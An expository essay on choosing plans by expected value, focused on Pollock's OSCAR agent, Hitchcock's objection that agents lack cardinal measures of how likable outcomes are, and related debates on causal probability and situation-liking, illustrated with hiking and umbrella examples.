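# Choosing among plans by expected value, and the problem of measuring how likable outcomes are

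## The expected-value rule and the numbers it needs

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, rather than what to believe. A long tradition in philosophy and economics holds that an agent facing a choice should, roughly, work out the possible results of each option and estimate how probable and how good each result is. On this view, the agent then averages the goodness of each option's results, weighted by probability, and takes the option with the highest average. Decision theorists call that average the option's expected value, or expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to this view, still describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to one's ends.

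Calculating an expected value requires numbers for how probable each outcome is and how good it would be. Most people have some practice with numerical probabilities, if only from weather forecasts, but much less with numbers for how good a result would be. A walker knows that she would rather have a dry walk than a wet one, but it is far from clear that she can express the strength of that preference as a number to use in the calculation. The philosopher John Pollock faced this as an engineering problem because he was designing an artificial agent that would choose by expected value. David Hitchcock, a philosopher at McMaster University, then raised it as an objection to the design.

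### Pollock's agent

Pollock, who worked at the University of Arizona, called his design OSCAR. *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality* (Hitchcock, 1999) describes a system that perceives its surroundings, forms beliefs about them, likes or dislikes the situation it believes it is in, makes plans to improve that situation, and then evaluates, adopts and carries out those plans. Pollock believed that such a system would have thoughts and feelings much as people do, and therefore the moral standing of a person.

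In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock calls the cycle the doxastic-conative loop, where "doxastic" refers to believing and "conative" to wanting or striving. The agent forms beliefs about the world, evaluates the world as those beliefs represent it, makes plans to bring the world closer to its liking, and acts on them. Its actions change the environment, which leads it to form new beliefs, and the cycle starts again. Pollock divides the practical side of the loop into five jobs: evaluating the world, adopting goals, constructing plans, adopting plans, and executing them. The agent uses the averaging rule when it adopts a plan. A plan here is a course of action that the agent can adopt now and carry out later, and it may have conditional steps, such as walking to the ridge but turning back if it rains.

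On the standard view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent's beliefs and her desires or values together determine what she chooses. Pollock adds a state more basic than desire, situation-liking, which is the felt degree to which an agent likes her present situation as she believes it to be. Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* (2002), counts this among the theory's strengths because it gives a ground for calling a desire mistaken. For example, an addict may badly want the drug but recognise that she would be better off without the desire.

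In *Rational Cognition*, Pollock works within artificial intelligence and takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the design stance. He asks how one would build a thinking agent and treats the structure of rational thought as a solution to that design problem. He judges the agent's way of thinking by how probable it is to bring about situations the agent likes, a standard he had already stated in *The Phylogeny of Rationality* (1993). A method of choice that requires quantities the agent cannot obtain fails by that standard.

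### The rule

Hitchcock reports the rule as an ideal. An agent choosing among plans would do the following:

1. List the possible outcomes of each plan.
2. Estimate how probable each outcome is, given that the agent adopts the plan.
3. Evaluate how likable each outcome would be.
4. Average the likabilities for each plan, using the probabilities as weights, and adopt a plan whose average is no lower than that of any other plan under consideration.

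As a formula:

EL(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × L(outcome)

EL(plan) is the plan's expected likability, and the sum runs over all the plan's outcomes. P(outcome | plan) is the probability of the outcome given the plan. L(outcome) is the outcome's likability, meaning how much the agent would like the situation if the agent's relevant beliefs about it were true.

Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, gives the same formula for single actions, with utilities in place of likabilities. The outcomes must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. If there are infinitely many outcomes, an integral replaces the sum. He then describes how AI planning researchers usually replace "action" in the classical theory with "plan", a substitution he later argues against.

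Under the expected-value rule, the agent averages over everything that might come of a plan, including things it never aimed at, because a plan that reaches its goal can still be a bad one. Pollock calls the unwelcome side effects execution costs and notes that there can be lucky side effects too. An agent with two equally good plans should pick one at random. Pollock illustrates the failure to do this with the medieval story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally tempting bales of hay. The rule ranks only the plans the agent has thought of, so an agent can follow it perfectly and still miss a better plan.

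Step 2 leaves open whether the probabilities should assume that the agent adopts the plan or that it actually carries the plan out. Step 3 involves another layer of averaging. Pollock's agent likes or dislikes situation tokens, which are complete, particular situations. An outcome such as "a dry hike" is a situation type, a partial description that fits many different hikes, so its likability is an average over the particular dry hikes that might occur. Hitchcock concludes that the agent needs numbers for particular situations before it can have any for outcomes.

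### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose an agent can stay home or go on a hike, and the chance of rain is one half. The agent gives a dry hike a likability of 10 and a wet hike a likability of 0. It likes staying home less than a dry hike but more than a wet one, and equally in any weather. The table shows the expected-value calculation for two such agents, who differ only in the likability they give to staying home.

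| Plan | If dry (½) | If wet (½) | Expected likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay home, first agent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stay home, second agent | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the rule, the first agent should go and the second should stay, even though both rank a dry hike above staying home and staying home above a wet hike. So knowing only how an agent ranks the outcomes isn't enough to work out what it should do under the rule.

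The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, has a case with the same structure. A walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry and unburdened, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Both sets of numbers rank the outcomes in the same order, but they lead to opposite recommendations. Unless the two sets reflect a real difference in the walker's preferences, the recommendation depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

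One can say exactly what the extra information is. Let p be the chance that the hike is dry. The hike then scores 10p, so the agent with home at 4 should go whenever p is above 0.4, and the agent with home at 6 should go whenever p is above 0.6. More generally, the chance of dry weather at which hiking and staying home come out level is

(L(home) − L(wet hike)) / (L(dry hike) − L(wet hike))

This is one difference in likability divided by another. It gives home's position between the worse hike and the better one on the scale of likability. A ranking doesn't determine that position, because home could be anywhere strictly between the two.

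### Ordinal, cardinal and ratio scales

Measurement theory classifies scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only the order of the things measured. The encyclopedia's example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which ranks topaz (8) above talc (1) because topaz scratches talc and talc does not scratch topaz. One could multiply every hardness by 5 and add 17, or raise 36 to the power of each hardness, and the new numbers would still show which minerals scratch which.

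Length, at the other extreme, is measured on a ratio scale. If one rod is twice as long as another, its length in inches is twice as large, and this is still true after both lengths are multiplied by 2.54 to convert them to centimetres. Adding 7 to every length would change that ratio, and the zero point can't be moved because zero inches means no length at all.

Temperature in degrees Celsius falls in between. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is equal to the step from 20 to 30, and the steps remain equal in Fahrenheit (50, 68, 86). But the claim that 20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10 does not survive conversion to Fahrenheit, because 68 is not twice 50. Such a scale is called cardinal, or interval. Its unit and zero are arbitrary, but differences between its numbers can be compared. The permitted changes are to multiply every number by a positive constant and then add a constant to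 each. The encyclopedia calls it a linear scale and reports that defenders of expected utility typically require utility to have one.

A cardinal scale is all that the averaging rule requires. Take any measure L and replace it with L′ = xL + y, where x is positive. Then:

EL′(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × (x·L(outcome) + y)

= x·EL(plan) + y, because the probabilities of the plan's outcomes sum to 1.

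Rescaling multiplies every plan's score by the same positive number and adds the same constant, y, so the plan that ranked first still does. In the hiking case, doubling every likability and adding 30 gives 50 for the dry hike, 30 for the wet one and 38 for the first agent's evening at home. The hike now scores 40, which still beats staying home. The proof also shows why Pollock's condition on outcomes matters. If the agent forgot an outcome and one plan's probabilities added up to only 0.9, that plan's score would rise by 0.9y while its rivals' scores rose by y, so moving the zero could change the choice.

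Changes that keep the order of the likabilities but distort the differences between them can change the recommendation. Squaring the likabilities of the second agent, who rated home at 6, gives 100, 36 and 0. The hike now scores 50 and home scores 36, so the recommendation changes from staying to going.

Pollock's agent also uses values to pick its goals. Pollock thinks it needs at most an ordinal measure for this, since a goal only has to have positive value. A ranking alone doesn't separate positive values from negative ones, so the agent would also have to mark the point at which it is indifferent, but it would not have to know how far above that point anything lies.

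### Choices that a ranking can settle

Some choices between plans are easier because they require only a ranking of the outcomes. If each plan has a single certain outcome, the agent can take the plan whose outcome it ranks highest. A ranking is also enough when two plans lead to the same pair of outcomes with different chances. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3 on Saturday and 0.5 on Sunday, and the agent cares only about whether the hike is dry. Saturday's hike has a higher expected value than Sunday's by 0.2 × (L(dry hike) − L(wet hike)), which is positive for any numbering that puts dry above wet.

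A ranking is also enough when one plan is better whatever happens. If an agent would like the ridge path more than the valley path in both dry and wet weather, the ridge path has the higher expected likability whatever the chance of rain, provided that the choice of path does not alter that chance. The encyclopedia gives a similar example with money, in which one act pays $1,000 more than the other in each possible state of the world. If larger sums have larger utilities and the states have the same probabilities under both acts, the act that pays more has the higher expected utility, no matter how much larger the utilities are.

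The choice between hiking and staying home has none of these features. Staying home is better if it rains and worse if it does not. Many ordinary decisions have this form, because the outcome of the safe option usually falls between the good and bad outcomes of the risky one.

### Why average at all

An agent cannot foresee which plan will lead to the most likable outcome, so under the expected-value rule it averages the likability of each plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. One may ask why an average is the correct way to combine likability and probability. Pollock admits that the idea is not immediately obvious, and recalls that it was not obvious to him as an undergraduate. He thinks people come to accept it by reflecting on actual examples of deliberation.

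The encyclopedia divides the more formal arguments into two kinds. The older kind appeals to the long run. If an agent faced the same hiking decision on a great many weekends, with an even chance of rain each time, its hikes would average close to 5 in likability. If its weekends at home were worth 4 each, always hiking would almost certainly give it a higher total. This is a good reason for an insurer or a habitual walker to use the expected-value rule, but its force is less clear for someone who will face a given choice only once.

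The other kind of argument appeals to coherence among preferences. It rests on representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences among uncertain options satisfy certain conditions, one can assign the agent probabilities and utilities so that it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Anyone who accepts the conditions as requirements of rationality therefore has some reason to accept the averaging too. Critics dispute the conditions, and the encyclopedia's entry on rival theories lists four sources of trouble: infinite or unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. By the time of his book *Thinking about Acting* (2006), Pollock had come to deny that agents can meaningfully compare plans by their expected utilities, according to the summary on his *Publications* page (2013).

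### Hitchcock's objection

Those disputes assume that the agent has a cardinal measure to average. Hitchcock objects that it is not clear that human beings have one. A programmer can assign numbers to the situations a simulated agent encounters, but people, he observes, do not consciously assign a number to how much they like their present situation.

A standard decision theorist could dismiss this problem. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, the standard theory requires only that utilities correctly describe an agent's preferences from outside. It does not offer maximising expected utility as a procedure for making decisions, and the agent need not see herself as maximising anything or even have the concept. Pollock cannot give this reply, because he insists that the agent itself must decide which plans to adopt and so must have access to the cardinal measure, which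 means it isn't enough for the measure to exist. He also concedes Hitchcock's starting point, that people cannot assign numbers to values just by looking inward and rarely reason explicitly by the expected-value rule.

In his 1999 paper, Hitchcock remarked with some surprise that the people he consulted had no difficulty rating how good they felt on a scale of 1 to 10. The remark, which he left out of the corresponding passage in 2002, seems to count against the objection but does not answer it. If someone says "four" on Monday and "six" on Tuesday, she has told us that Tuesday was better. But her ratings may only rank how good she felt, in which case the step from 4 to 6 need not be the same size as the step from 6 to 8, and an average depends on the sizes of those steps.

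Pollock's own proposal is less direct. He thinks that people have a "quantitative feel" for how much they like a situation, which allows them to compare differences. Suppose a person has been in four particular situations, a, b, c and d, and liked a more than b and c more than d. Pollock holds that she can tell by introspection whether the gap between a and b was larger than, smaller than or the same size as the gap between c and d. He then constructs a cardinal measure from such judgements. Hitchcock finds the claim about introspection quite plausible, but he doubts that the construction's "further rather complicated assumptions" about how the judgements fit together are justified. He does not say in the paper which of them he thinks is false.

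In the hike example, if there is an even chance of rain, the agent only needs to judge which gap is larger. The agent should go if the gap from home up to a dry hike is larger than the gap from a wet hike up to home. If the chance of rain drops to 0.3, the agent should stay home only if the lower gap is more than seven thirds the size of the upper one. A person who feels that the lower gap is larger does not yet know whether it is that much larger.

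## How probable each outcome is, given the plan

The probabilities in the expected-value rule depend on whether "given the plan" refers to adopting the plan or to carrying it out. Hitchcock states the rule in terms of adoption. According to Pollock, AI planning researchers usually equate a plan's value with the value of executing it, which means performing its steps in the prescribed order.

The difference between adopting a plan and carrying it out matters whenever an agent might do the first but not the second. Suppose a walker can reach the trail only by bus, and there is a 10% chance, whatever the weather, that the bus is not running. As before, she likes a dry hike at 10, a wet hike at 0 and a day at home at 4, and the chance of rain is one half. If she carries out the plan, its expected likability is 5. If she would learn at breakfast that the bus was not running, she would then stay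 home, so the expected likability of adopting the plan is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. If she would find out only after a morning at the bus stop, which she also likes at 0, it is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5.

Both figures are still higher than the 4 she gives a day at home. But if she rated a day at home 4.7, the risk of a morning at the bus stop would make staying home the better plan, and she would miss this if she scored the hike on the assumption that it goes ahead. A failure that merely leaves her at home can't reverse her choice between hiking and staying home, but it could make a third plan better than the hike, such as a trip to the cinema worth 4.95.

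### Agents cannot always do what they choose

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argues that the ordinary expected-value rule gives sensible advice only if agents can infallibly do whatever they choose, an assumption he calls action omnipotence. In one of his examples, someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle your right one. Your right finger is paralysed, and you don't know whether it will have recovered by then. Under the ordinary rule, the expected value of wiggling the right finger is $100 however slim the chance of recovery, because the average covers only cases in which the finger moves.

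One natural repair is to evaluate trying to perform an act instead of performing it. Trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $100 times the chance of success, so if the left finger is sure to work, you should choose the right one when that chance is above 0.1. Pollock once accepted this repair but gave it up because agents cannot always try to perform an act. If someone shows you a wooden block, burns it in an incinerator and then asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying.

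If you believe a block has burned up, that belief prevents you from trying to paint it, even if the burning was a trick and the block is safe. If the block really had burned but you thought it was sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you could try to paint it by switching them on. An agent may also be unable to try because it has no paint or doesn't know which block to paint. An agent decides before it acts, so even if it is certain of its present beliefs, it can't be certain that it will be able to try when the time comes.

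Pollock also rejects the proposal, close to a view he held in 1995, that an agent should evaluate its decisions. He writes that deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife and make him feel guilty, even if running would do neither. He might also decide to go to the grocery store and then let other tasks distract him all afternoon. He thinks the chance of getting distracted affects the value of deciding to go but not whether he should go. The second claim is open to doubt. If a walker knows that she often oversleeps, the chance that she won't turn up seems relevant to whether she should offer to bring her group's only map.

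### Expected utility in Pollock's sense

Pollock wants a score that reflects both the chance of failing and the chance of being unable to try. Multiplying the value of success by its probability leaves out the harm a failed attempt can do. Someone who tries to move a boulder with a pry bar may fail and pull a muscle. The expected value of trying includes such harm, but multiplying that value by the chance of being able to try can rank a worse action above a better one. Suppose you will receive $10 whatever you do. Action A would bring another $10, but you have only an even chance of being able to try it. Action B would certainly bring another $1. The products are $10 for A, which is half of $20, and $11 for B, even though A adds $5 on average and B adds only $1.

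Pollock therefore discounts only what the attempt would add:

expected utility(A) = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nil | can try A)]

EV is expected value, and "nil" means attempting none of the actions under consideration. Pollock now uses "expected utility" only for this quantity, and no longer as another name for expected value. The last term is conditional on the agent being able to try A, because that ability may be valuable in itself. Suppose you have a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill, and A is turning that bill round in your hand. You can try A only if you have won, but turning the bill adds nothing to the $20.

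Taking a difference also means the agent needs only a cardinal scale. Adding a constant to every likability would raise the simple products by different amounts and could change which is highest, but the constant cancels out of the difference.

The formula looks contrived, as Pollock admits, but it has a simple meaning. Let p be the chance that the agent can try. Then:

- Trying if possible, and otherwise doing nothing, is worth p × EV(try A) + (1 − p) × EV(nil | cannot try A).
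- Doing nothing in either case is worth p × EV(nil | can try A) + (1 − p) × EV(nil | cannot try A).

Subtracting the second from the first gives Pollock's expected utility, so ranking actions by his formula is the same as ranking policies of the form "try to do A if you can try". For the walker who hears about the bus at breakfast, the expected utility of the hike is 0.9 × (5 − 4) = 0.9, which is the difference between 4.9 and 4. Pollock's policy is also a better reading of "given the plan" than adoption or execution, because it includes the cases where an attempt fails or never begins.

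### Evidence and influence

The probabilities can still mislead the agent if they reflect correlations that its action does not cause. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the walker carries an umbrella on half of all days, usually because she has seen a bad forecast. It rains on 90% of the days when she carries it and 10% of the days when she does not. The table compares her two options using the overall chance of rain, then using the chance of rain given whether she carries the umbrella.

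| Action | Likability if wet | Likability if dry | Average with rain at ½ | Average with conditional chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry umbrella | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

If she has no forecast today, she should carry the umbrella. But if she chose by the conditional probabilities, she would leave it behind, because she would be treating the correlation between umbrellas and rain as a reason not to carry one.

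Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities, which measure how strongly an action would indicate an outcome, while causal decision theory uses probabilities that measure how much the action would do to bring the outcome about. Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, argues that the evidential theory does not adequately account for what agents know about causal connections between actions and outcomes.

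Pollock agrees, using an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In the example, smoking is pleasant and harmless, but one gene causes both a desire to smoke and a predisposition to cancer. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so an agent who follows the evidential probabilities will abstain. Pollock thinks this is clearly a mistake, since abstaining does not remove the gene.

Defenders of the evidential theory can reply that agents usually know more than these examples suggest. Once the walker has read the forecast, carrying an umbrella gives her no further evidence about the rain. A person who notices a desire to smoke already has the relevant evidence about the gene, and giving in to the desire may add none. In such cases the two theories agree. The reply is less helpful for an agent whose choices give it evidence that it can't get by examining its own beliefs and desires.

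Pollock's own version of causal probability relies on the order of events in time. He considers the possible states of the world before the action, which he calls backgrounds, then inserts the action and works out what would follow. An ordinary conditional probability can be broken down in the same way, so it is easy to compare the two:

ordinary: P(O | A) = Σ P(B | A) × P(O | A and B)

causal: C-PROB_A(O) = Σ P(B) × P(O | A and B)

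O is the outcome, A is the action, and each sum runs over the backgrounds B. The formulas differ only in the weight they give each background. The causal formula uses the background's probability before the action, so the action can't count as evidence about what came before it. If rain falls exactly when a weather front is approaching, there are two backgrounds, front and no front. The causal probability of rain is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ whether or not the walker takes the umbrella, while the ordinary conditional probability is 0.9 if she takes it.

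The two formulas give the same result when the action is statistically independent of the backgrounds, which Pollock thinks is usually the case. His definition treats actions as instantaneous, but a hike takes time. He notes that the calculation becomes much more complicated when an action overlaps in time with its background or outcome.

An agent should still take into account what it would learn from being able to act. Pollock illustrates this with a war game in which the enemy may destroy an aeroplane before the player can attack with it. If the aeroplane survives, earlier attacks are more likely to have crippled the enemy's air force, so the new attack is more likely to succeed. Whether the bus runs could likewise be evidence about the weather. Suppose its 10% failure rate is due entirely to storms on wet days, and the walker hears about cancellations at breakfast. She then has a 0.5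 chance of a dry hike, a 0.4 chance of a wet one and a 0.1 chance of a day at home, so adopting the plan is worth 5.4. This is more than the 5 she could expect if the bus always ran, because she stays at home on some days when the hike would have been wet.

### Where the probabilities come from

So far we have taken the walker's probabilities as given. On the subjective view, they are her degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these credences, so a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability, for example by never being negative.

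Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey developed theories that tie degrees of belief, or credences, to preferences. One can measure a single credence with a bet. For example, the walker could choose between two bets with the same prize, one she wins if Saturday is dry and one she wins if she draws a white ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she is indifferent when 70 of the balls are white, her credence in a dry Saturday is 0.7. Because the prize is the same, we don't need to know how much she likes it. Related bets can measure utility.

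In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock claims that subjective probability makes no sense for realistic agents. One problem is the number of probabilities they would need. In *The Need for an Epistemology*, he argues that designers of a planetary rover can't assume it has a complete probability distribution, and that it must plan with "thin" knowledge of probabilities. He also objects that the laws of probability assign 1 to every necessary truth, even though a rational person may have no good reason to believe some of them, such as a theorem she has never seen proved.

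In *Pollock on probability in epistemology*, Fitelson (2010) replies that the laws of probability require probability 1 only for the tautologies of a chosen simple language. A Bayesian can follow the philosopher Daniel Garber and treat "these axioms entail this theorem" as a single sentence with no internal structure, then give it a probability below 1. Fitelson concedes that this is still an idealisation, since people can fail to recognise even simple tautologies.

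Pollock also objects that if degrees of justification are probabilities, people can't safely reason from several uncertain premises, because the conclusion may be less probable than any of them. Fitelson answers that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. With two premises at 0.95, the conclusion is at least 0.9 probable. This is reassuring for short arguments, but with ten such premises the guaranteed minimum is only 0.5, and reasoning about a plan with many steps may easily need ten.

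A subjectivist can also say that credences are useful where good statistics are missing. Someone deciding whether to marry or change career has no long series of identical cases to consult, but she can still say which bets she would accept. Pollock's requirement that the agent itself be able to use the numbers weakens this reply. Even if an observer could infer her credences from her bets, she would still need a way to arrive at them while deciding, and a reason to trust them.

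Pollock would have the walker start from general facts about frequencies. His basic notion is nomic probability, which Fitelson explains as a proportion among physically possible cases. If she has good evidence that 70% of Saturdays in May are dry, she may infer that this Saturday has a 0.7 chance of being dry. The inference is defeasible, meaning it is reasonable but further information, such as a forecast of storms, can overturn it.

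She may also have frequencies that support different estimates. Suppose she knows how often May Saturdays are dry and how often days with a falling barometer are dry, but has no records of May Saturdays with a falling barometer. The laws of probability alone allow the probability that such a Saturday is dry to be anything from 0 to 1. Pollock proposes a function that estimates this probability from the two known frequencies and the general frequency of dry days.

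Fitelson has doubts about how Pollock moves from frequencies to beliefs. Suppose 1 man in 10,000 has a certain disease, and a test for it has false-positive and false-negative rates of 1 in 1,000. A man who tests positive still has about a 0.9 probability of being healthy. Pollock's principle seems to make the positive result a strong reason to believe that he is healthy. Fitelson finds this counterintuitive, because the result raises the probability that he is ill.

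This is a problem for Pollock's theory of belief, but much less of one for his account of choice. A man deciding whether to have treatment needs the figures 0.9 and 0.1 to calculate an expected value, and both sides can supply them. He would go wrong only if he rounded 0.9 up to a plain belief that he is healthy and ignored the 0.1 chance that he is not. A more serious difficulty for Pollock is deciding which frequencies to use. A reviewer of Pollock's *Causal probability* (2002) observed that the system depends on knowing which properties support generalisation and when one inference defeats another, and expected many readers to find this hard to accept. A Bayesian may suspect that these decisions reintroduce personal judgement.

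### Reducing the future to a few branches

The tree for the bus and the hike had only three branches: a dry hike, a wet hike and a day at home. A full description of what might happen would have vastly more. Pollock calculates that 300 two-valued variables give 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰. That is about a trillion times the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe, and he thinks 300 variables is far too few for real life. An agent has to assume that most differences between states don't affect what it should do.

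In principle, Pollock reaches the short list of backgrounds by starting with a complete description of the world before the action and removing whatever does not affect the probability of the outcome. In the smoking example, whether the person's parents had the gene can be removed because it makes no difference to the probability of cancer once one knows whether the person has it. Some factors that do affect the outcome can also be left out of the backgrounds. Growing up on a nuclear waste dump might raise the risk of cancer, but if smoking gives no evidence about where someone grew up, the agent can average over that factor. The agent then needs only two backgrounds, gene and no gene, instead of the four that both factors would give.

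A real agent seldom knows in advance what is irrelevant, so it has to presume irrelevance until it learns otherwise. Pollock argues that it is reasonable to treat things as statistically independent unless we have information to the contrary. The walker, for example, doesn't have to prove that the price of copper has no effect on the bus. In *Locally Global Planning* (2000), Pollock applies a similar approach to interactions between plans.

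In *Against Optimality*, Pollock gives an example of an agent that has to revise its assumptions. A planetary rover discovers that sand of a certain colour tends to be loose and powdery, and that it gets bogged down in it. Until then it could ignore the sand's colour when planning routes, but now it has to steer around those patches.

Pollock derives the presumption from theorems about proportions in finite sets as the sets grow without limit. He concludes that the inference has probability 1 of giving the right result, although exceptions remain possible. But the cases an agent meets are not a random sample of all possible cases, and things that matter to the same plan often share a cause. Suppose the walker has a taxi as a backup for the bus, and each has a 10% chance of failing. Both fail 1% of the time if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same storms stop both.

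Small omissions can also add up. If each of a plan's twenty steps has an independent 2% chance of a mishap the agent has not considered, the chance of at least one mishap is about one in three. A single rare outcome may matter just as much if it is bad enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident with a likability of −5,000 would reduce the expected likability of the hike from 5 to about 0. An agent therefore needs at least a rough idea of how good or bad a branch would be, as well as how probable it is, before pruning it from its tree.

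People seem to make such errors about their own projects. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, and it can persist even when a person knows that similar tasks have overrun, perhaps because she pictures the main steps going as intended and leaves out the many small delays. She can correct for this by inferring the probability from past frequencies. If the walker has reached the trail late on eight of her last ten hikes, she should start with a probability of about 0.8 that she will be late again.

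But the inference is defeasible, so she can set the figure aside whenever she has reason to think today is different. She can nearly always find a reason, such as a new alarm clock or an earlier bus. Before setting the figure aside, she should ask how often changes like these have got her there on time.

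## How likable an outcome would be

The walker's tree needs a likability for each branch as well as a probability. Because an outcome such as "a dry hike" is a situation type, Hitchcock describes its likability as a weighted average over the situation tokens that fit it:

L(outcome) = Σ P(token | outcome and plan) × L(token)

Suppose dry hikes come in two kinds. On a clear day, the walker can see the sea from the ridge, and the hike has a likability of 12. On a hazy day, its likability is 7. If 60% of her dry hikes are clear, the likability of a dry hike is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10, the figure she has used so far. She could also treat the two kinds as separate outcomes. With an even chance of rain, the expected value of the hike would be 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, as before. The expected value stays the same however finely she divides the outcomes, as long as she uses the right probabilities.

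The weights depend on the plan. If she sets out late, when haze has usually built up, perhaps only 10% of dry hikes are clear. A dry hike is then worth 7.5 and the plan 3.75, which is less than the 4 she gives a day at home. The chance of rain and her liking for each kind of hike are the same as before. If she had relied on her memory that dry hikes are worth 10, she would have wrongly chosen to hike.

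"A clear hike" is still a type, and she could keep dividing it. As with the branches of her tree, she can stop once she has no reason to think further details matter.

### Wanting, liking and enjoying

Calculating the average requires a measure of how much the agent likes each token, but people evaluate things in several ways that can conflict. Pollock argues that situation-liking, or how much the agent likes being in the situation, should override any desire or feature-liking that conflicts with it.

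Pollock's main example is a woman who longs to travel abroad. When she finally goes, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and she is frightened among strangers whose language she doesn't speak. She had overlooked some probable outcomes, such as cramped seats and jet lag. She had thought about the food but wrongly expected to like it. Pollock says we would regard her as irrational if she still wanted to travel once she knew what it was like.

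Pollock then imagines that she travels for years without noticing that she never enjoys it. If asked, she says she really likes foreign travel. Pollock thinks this is true in one sense, because she does have that attitude towards travel. But travel doesn't tend to make her enjoy herself, and she can be as ignorant of this as of any other causal generalisation. If she knew it, she should count travel as bad for her, whatever her attitude towards it. Pollock describes the opposite mistake in himself. He always enjoys skiing when he goes, but knowing this doesn't make him want to go, and he considers that irrational.

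Situation-liking is a feeling and needs no particular object. Someone having a cavity filled may like his situation less than he will tomorrow, even if his beliefs about his life are the same on both days. Pollock describes situation-liking as a conglomerate of all the positive feelings people can have. The philosopher Elijah Millgram similarly says that pleasure often involves a sensation but never requires any particular one. Hitchcock thinks the breadth of situation-liking is an advantage over theories based on pleasure and pain. John Stuart Mill said he would rather be Socrates dissatisfied than a satisfied pig, and an agent of the kind Pollock describes can agree, because it may like Socrates' situation more.

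The breadth also makes the theory harder to test. Pollock says that the only way to define situation-liking more precisely is probably by its role, which is to supply the basic evaluations behind goals and plans. If that were the whole definition, situation-liking would be the final standard for judging goals and plans by definition. The substantive claim is that a feeling plays this role and that people can detect this feeling by introspection.

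Pollock also has a design argument for starting from feelings. Suppose an engineer wants an artificial agent to value democracy. The agent can't do so until it has the concept, which requires a good deal of knowledge about the world, so it must acquire most of its values as it learns. Hunger, pain and fatigue can affect how much it likes its situation before it has any such concepts, and conditioning can later attach liking to its beliefs. Pollock admits this mechanism is crude. The argument makes it plausible that other values originate in feelings, but it doesn't show that feelings should be the final test of those values.

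### Desire and goodness as alternatives

An alternative is to evaluate outcomes by how well they satisfy the agent's desires. Desires based on ignorance are a problem for this view, so its defenders usually follow the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and appeal to what the agent would desire if fully informed. This solves the traveller's case, since she would presumably no longer want to travel if she knew what it was like.

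Pollock replies that some desires survive full information. The smell of a dish heavy with garlic may create an overwhelming desire to eat it, even in someone who knows that it will taste worse than it smells and upset her stomach. A defender could count only desires that the agent, on reflection, wants to have, but must then explain why she would reject the desire for the garlic dish. If the reason is that she won't like eating it or how she feels afterwards, the defender has conceded Pollock's point.

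Choices are an even less reliable guide than desires to how likable an outcome is. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from "experienced utility", how pleasant or unpleasant it is. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. He often uses the bad one, and his choices don't reveal that it hurts him.

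Another option is to treat judgements of goodness as basic. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, argues that likings are too partial to guide rational choice. One may like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous. One may want to read John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* for its insights and dread its hundreds of pages. Wedgwood says that such conflicts aren't irrational, but that they produce no consistent ranking. He holds that a rational agent should instead maximise the expectation of a certain kind of goodness.

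Wedgwood's examples are more damaging to feature-likings than to situation-liking. In Pollock's theory, several dispositions respond to a situation at once and together produce one overall feeling. Someone at dinner with the witty, callous man may have mixed feelings about him and still like the evening to some degree. Wedgwood's objection is stronger when a relevant consideration has no effect on the feeling. Hitchcock gives the extreme example of a parent who is indifferent to whether a baby is healthy or sick, and says that nothing in Pollock's account permits rational criticism of that indifference. A judgement that the baby's health is good would take account of the consideration that has no effect on the parent's feeling.

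Pollock answers that no one has plausibly explained how an agent could learn about objective goods. Even with such an explanation, the measurement problem would remain. In Wedgwood's illustration, an agent considers a prospect equally likely to be good to degree 0 or to degree 10, so its expected goodness is 5. Calculating that average requires a cardinal scale of goodness, just as calculating Pollock's average requires a cardinal scale of liking. The two theories may well lead to the same choice between a hike and a day at home. Pollock's theory is more convincing as an account of what would go well for the agent than as an account of everything the agent has reason to do.

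### Likable, not merely liked

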